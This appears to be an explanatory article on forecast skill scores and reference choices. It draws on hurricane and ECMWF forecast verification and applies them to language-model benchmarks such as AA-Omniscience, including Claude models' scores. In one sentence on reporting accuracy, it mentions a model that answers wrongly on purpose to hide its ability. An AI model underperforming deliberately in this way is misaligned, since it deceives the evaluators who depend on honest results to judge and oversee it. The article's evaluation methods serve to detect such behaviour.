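| 98% | 0.0196 | 0.012 | 0.39 | −0.5 to 0.6 | −0.005 to 0.02 |

The two skill scores are almost the same, but only the first is good evidence of skill, because the second depends on just four wrong answers. In about 2% of repeated tests, the second model would make no mistakes and its skill would be undefined (the range leaves these tests out). The last column is easier to interpret, since it shows that the 98% model and its reference are very close either way.

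*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) shows that the ratio is also biased in small samples. If two forecasters of a quantity such as temperature make random errors of the same typical size, their true relative skill is zero. But the expected skill score of one against the other is −2/(N − 2), where N is the number of forecasts, which gives −0.25 for ten forecasts and about −0.01 for 200. The difference between their scores does not have this bias.

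### What evaluators can do

Evaluators should fix the reference before testing so that they can't pick a flattering one afterwards. *Verification*, a textbook chapter on weather forecasts by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, calls careful selection of the reference "vital". A base rate used as the reference should come from older questions, so that it is a known number and the skill score stays proper.

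Publishing the raw Brier score and accuracy lets readers calculate skill against any constant reference. Accuracy also lets them spot a model that answers wrongly on purpose, which they would miss from its Brier score alone. Wheatcroft would drop the skill score, partly because some uncertainty is unavoidable and a perfect score is often impossible. That seems too strict, since a skill score helps readers who don't know whether a Brier score of 0.15 is good, but it should always appear with the raw Brier score and accuracy.

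To compare two models, an evaluator should subtract one's squared error from the other's on each question and average the differences. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations. Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose each model's squared error has a standard deviation of 0.25 across 200 questions, with a correlation of 0.7 between the models. The standard error of the difference is then 0.014, compared with 0.025 if the models had answered separate sets of questions (author's calculation).

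Any skill score also needs an error range. A measurement without an error estimate is meaningless, according to an old saying that the climate researcher David Stephenson applies to skill scores. An evaluator can get a range by resampling the questions many times and recalculating the score each time.

Reporting skill against more than one reference shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of reference. Switching from one fixed, shared reference to another can't reverse the order of two models, because each reference divides both models' scores by the same number. Measuring each model against its own accuracy can reverse the order, so a ranking made that way should always be reported alongside one that uses a shared reference.

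## How does the reference change the account of progress?

Successive models can look better against one reference and worse against another, because some references change along with the models or the questions. A model's own base rate changes with every release. If evaluators instead run the same old model on every new test, any change in its score comes from the test. Weather services use fixed references to tell better forecasting from weather that is easier to predict.

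### When the raw score improves and the skill falls

Suppose a model is right half the time and has a Brier score of 0.20. Always stating 50% would score 0.25, so its skill against its own base rate is 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.20. Its successor is right 90% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.08. Always stating 90% would score 0.09, so the successor's skill is only 1 − 0.08/0.09 = 0.11.

The successor's better raw score means that its stated probabilities are much closer to what happens, which matters to a user who acts on them. Its lower skill means that a user who already knows each model's overall accuracy learns less from the successor's individual confidences. For that user, the successor's confidences reduce the squared error by 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the older model's.

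The fall in skill doesn't show that the successor is worse at flagging its errors. Suppose both models are calibrated and each uses two confidence levels equally often. To get the scores above, the older model's levels must be about 72% and 28%, and the successor's 100% and 80%. A user who checks the less confident half of 100 answers finds 36 of the older model's 50 errors, but all 10 of the successor's. If the successor instead gave ten answers 60% confidence and the other ninety 93%, its Brier score would be the same, but checking 50 answers, starting with the least confident, would find only about 7 of the 10 errors (author's calculations).

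### Harder storms or worse forecasts?

Every year, the US National Hurricane Center has to explain whether its forecasts changed or the storms did. It compares its track errors with those of CLIPER5, a simple program that combines climatology and persistence and has no information about the current state of the atmosphere. For wind speed, it uses a similar program, Decay-SHIFOR5. It reports its skill relative to these programs as a percentage. Neither program improves from one season to the next, so when a program's errors grow, the storms have probably become harder to predict.

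The table gives three results from Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. Each cell compares the average for 2020–24 with 2025.

| Forecast | Official error | Reference error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic wind speed, 5 days ahead (knots) | 13.6 → 20.4 | 19.9 → 37.8 | 32% → 46% |
| Atlantic track, 4 days ahead (nautical miles) | 128.7 → 110.5 | 366.2 → 381.4 | 65% → 71% |
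| Eastern Pacific track, 12 hours ahead (nautical miles) | 22.4 → 18.6 | 38.2 → 32.4 | 41% → 43% |

In the first row, skill rose even though the official error grew by half, because the reference's error nearly doubled. Three Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5 that year, and an unusually large share of the forecasts involved storms that strengthened very quickly.

The last row shows the reverse, with the official error falling by 17% and the reference's by 15%. If skill had not changed, the easier storms would have brought the official error down from 22.4 to 19.0 nautical miles, so better forecasting accounts for only the remaining drop of 0.4 (author's calculation). For five-day forecasts, the official error fell by 26% and the reference's by only 1%, so nearly all of that gain came from better forecasting.

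Whether a forecast error looks like progress depends on the reference. The center's Atlantic track error two days ahead was 53.4 nautical miles in 2025, 9% better than the average for the previous five years. But it was no better than in 2024, when track errors set record lows at every lead time, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025). It also narrowly missed the official goal of 52 nautical miles. Track skill, however, was close to its all-time high.

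Some critics argue that these simple programs measure difficulty badly, and would use the average of several good forecasting models instead. Cangialosi and colleagues cite an unpublished study by the center in reply. Between 1990 and 2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead. For wind speed, the figure was between 50% and 69% at every range. That is good enough for judging a season, though they accept that the programs are less useful for a single storm. The average might track difficulty more closely, but it would improve as its member models improved, so the score would not show any progress that all the models shared.

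Even a fixed reference needs an occasional update. The National Hurricane Center refitted CLIPER5 in 2005, using storms up to 2004. If the center applied an update like this only to later years, scores from before and after it would not be comparable. Its *Forecast verification* page instead compares official errors back to 1970 with errors from the current versions of both programs.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses a much stronger fixed reference, forecasts from an older system called ERA5. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report that the error in tropical cyclone positions three days ahead fell to just under 150 km, the lowest so far. But relative to ERA5, the error had been roughly constant for several years. They attribute the record partly to storms that were easier to predict that season and partly to recent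 upgrades.

ERA5 can also show that an apparent decline isn't the forecasters' fault. ECMWF's skill at forecasting rain started to fall in 2022, but ERA5's fell too, which suggests that the weather was responsible. Haiden and colleagues use persistence in the same way. Errors in six-day forecasts reached record lows in both hemispheres, but the northern record is better evidence of progress because the persistence forecast had got worse there. In the southern hemisphere it had improved slightly, which probably helped.

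### A frozen model as the reference

An evaluator of language models can copy ECMWF's method by running one frozen older model on every new set of questions, with the same prompt and grader as the new models. Suppose the frozen model gets a net score of 5 on this year's test and the newest model gets 40. Next year's test is harder, so the frozen model gets −20 and that year's newest model gets 30. The top score has dropped by 10 points, but the gain over the frozen model has grown from 35 to 50.

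ForecastBench has something like this by accident. Its superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so any later change in their index comes from the questions, not the forecasters.

Developers more often compare a new model with their previous release, which is the counterpart of persistence. This comparison helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but it measures progress over several releases poorly. A bad release makes the next one look good, and a slow decline can go unnoticed. On a test with 3,000 questions, the difference between two similar models' net scores might have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a loss of half a point would be too small to detect. After eight such releases the loss would be 4 points, which a comparison with the original model would detect (author's calculation, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between the models' results).

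Some tests already use a frozen model to fix their scale. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes two tests of professional work that rate models by comparing their outputs in pairs. One sets GPT-5.5 at 1,000 points and the other sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, and each test rates every other model relative to its anchor. The second test was anchored to human experts, at 1,000 points, until September 2026. A rating of 1,600 on that test therefore meant something different in August than in October, even for the same model.

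A frozen reference model can become unavailable, because companies withdraw old models. Artificial Analysis had to replace the model that graded AA-Omniscience for this reason. A model with downloadable weights is a safer choice. A frozen model also has no information about events after its training, so a test with many recent questions would exaggerate how much newer models have improved. When an evaluator eventually has to replace the reference, they should run the old and new ones on the same questions so that readers can convert one scale to the other.

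### What happened when AA-Omniscience changed

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the first version of AA-Omniscience with v1.1. The company removed questions that had become too easy ("saturated") and the 600 it had published from the first version, corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. The total fell from 6,000 questions to 3,000. Most models scored lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the dataset, "not model regression".

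That explanation is almost certainly right, because the comparison covers the same models on both versions of the test. Editing the test doesn't change a released model, so each model is in effect a fixed reference.

However, the leading models' results don't show the fall clearly. The first column below comes from Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in September, and the second comes from the v1.1 page in November. Command A+'s first figure is an exception, as it dates from the model's release in May.

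| Model and measure | v1 | v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, net score | 43 | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high), net score | 44 | 46 or less, if tested |
| Command A+, hallucination rate | 14% | 14% |

The limit for Astra follows from its absence from the top three on v1.1, where third place scored 46.

Fable 5.1's rise is surprising, because removing easy questions should lower every score. If a model got all the removed questions right, and they made up a fraction s of the test, its net score n (as a fraction) becomes

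(n − s)/(1 − s)

If a fifth of the questions had been removed and nothing else had changed, Fable 5.1 would have dropped from 43 to 29. The new and corrected questions must have made up the difference. Some answers marked wrong under the old answer key may have been right.

The formula also shows an advantage of reporting progress as a skill score against a frozen model. The next table applies the same cut to Claude 4.1 Opus, which led the test at its launch in 2025 (author's calculation).

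| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 29 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 5 | −19 |
| Difference | 38 | 48 |
| Skill of Fable 5.1 against Opus | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Removing the easy questions increases the difference in points, although neither model has changed. The skill score stays at 0.40 because the gap between Opus's score and a perfect score grows in the same proportion.

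This works only if the frozen model also got the removed questions right. CritPt, a physics test, has a hard version that leaves out the 30 of its 70 problems that seven leading models solved on every attempt. Suppose a new model solves all 30 of the removed problems and 20 of the other 40, while an older model solves 10 of the 30 and 4 of the 40. The new model's skill against the older one is (50 − 14)/(70 − 14) = 0.64 on the full test, but (20 − 4)/(40 − 4) = 0.44 on the hard version (author's calculation). Selecting questions that today's best models get wrong therefore removes some of the evidence that they have improved.

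A model tested on both versions can also link them. The top net score was 44 in September and 54 in November, when Gemini 4 Carbon was leading, but these scores come from different versions of the test and can't be compared directly. The leader was 1 point ahead of Fable 5.1 on the old version and 8 points ahead on the new one (author's calculation). This is better evidence that the top models improved, although it depends on a single reference model, and the new version seems to have been unusually easy for Fable 5.1.

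The new version also has a check for leaked questions. At launch, the average difference between 86 models' scores on its public and private questions was only 0.2 points, so the two sets are about equally hard. If later models do much better on the public set, they have probably seen those questions in training.

### A year of Claude models

Scores for Anthropic's Claude models on the first version of AA-Omniscience run from November 2025 to September 2026. Jackson and colleagues gave Claude 4.1 Opus 4.8 points at launch. Doroshenko's newsletter gives 26.2 for Claude Opus 4.7 in April, and the later scores are for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The table compares each score with zero, which is what a model that never answers would get, and with the score of Claude 4.1 Opus, the frozen reference. The last two columns repeat the comparison with a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer (author's calculations).

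| Model and date | Net score (never answering = 0) | Gain over Claude 4.1 Opus | Score with 3-point penalty | Gain over Claude 4.1 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 4.8 | 0 | −57 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 26.2 | 21 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 40 | 35 | −2 | 55 |
| Claude Fable 5, September 2026 | 43.4 | 39 | −1 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 43.4 | 39 | −4 | 53 |

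With a one-point penalty, the account of progress is almost the same with either reference: Claude went from barely worth consulting to clearly worth consulting. Both references are fixed and all the models took the same test, so changing the reference only moves the zero by 4.8 points.

With a three-point penalty, the two references give different results. Fable 5.1 has gained 53 points per 100 questions over the 2025 model, a very large improvement that a developer could truthfully report. A critic could just as truthfully report that it still scores 4 points lower than a model that never answers. A user for whom a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good would have been better off not asking these questions in 2025, and this was still true in September 2026, though by a much smaller margin.

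Using the previous release as the reference gives a third account. Fable 5.1 seems to have gained about 3 points over Fable 5's June score, but it shows no gain over Fable 5's September score. Artificial Analysis upgraded its grader between those dates, and it says that the upgrades to its tests raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With the three-point penalty, Fable 5.1 does slightly worse than Fable 5 because it gives more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

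The long-run gain of 39 points also has weaknesses. Claude 4.1 Opus's score comes from the original grader, and a fair comparison would regrade its old answers with the new one. The Fable models are also more expensive than the Opus models, so some of the improvement came from moving to a more expensive model. Neither problem could explain most of the gain.

Measured by rank, Claude slipped one place while its net score rose ninefold. It was first in November 2025, second of 367 entries in April and second again in September.

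### The case for absolute scores

An error does the same harm however badly the reference did. A family in Florida deciding whether to evacuate five days before landfall had to rely on wind forecasts from the center that were wrong by 20 knots on average in 2025, roughly the difference between one hurricane category and the next. The center has good reason to make its official goals absolute. In 2025 it missed its goal for wind speed two days ahead, with an error of 13.7 knots against a target of 10, even though its skill at forecasting wind was close to a record.

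For Claude, the relevant absolute measure is the share of all questions answered wrongly, which fell from 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 24% for Fable 5.1. This improvement is much smaller than the rise in net score from 5 to 43, because most of that rise came from extra right answers. If people asked the newer model twice as many questions of this kind as they asked the older one, they would receive about 1.5 times as many false answers (author's calculation).

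An absolute score doesn't show why something improved, though. The 2025 gain in 12-hour track forecasts for the eastern Pacific came mostly from storms that were easy to forecast. ECMWF publishes both relative and absolute scores. It compares its forecasts with ERA5, and it also tracks the share of its temperature forecasts that have a large error, which fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years.

ECMWF's figure is based on the weather people had, whereas AA-Omniscience's 24% is based on questions its developers chose because leading models found them difficult. Most users ask easier questions and probably get fewer wrong answers. To estimate how often a model misleads its users, an evaluator would have to grade its answers to a representative sample of their questions.
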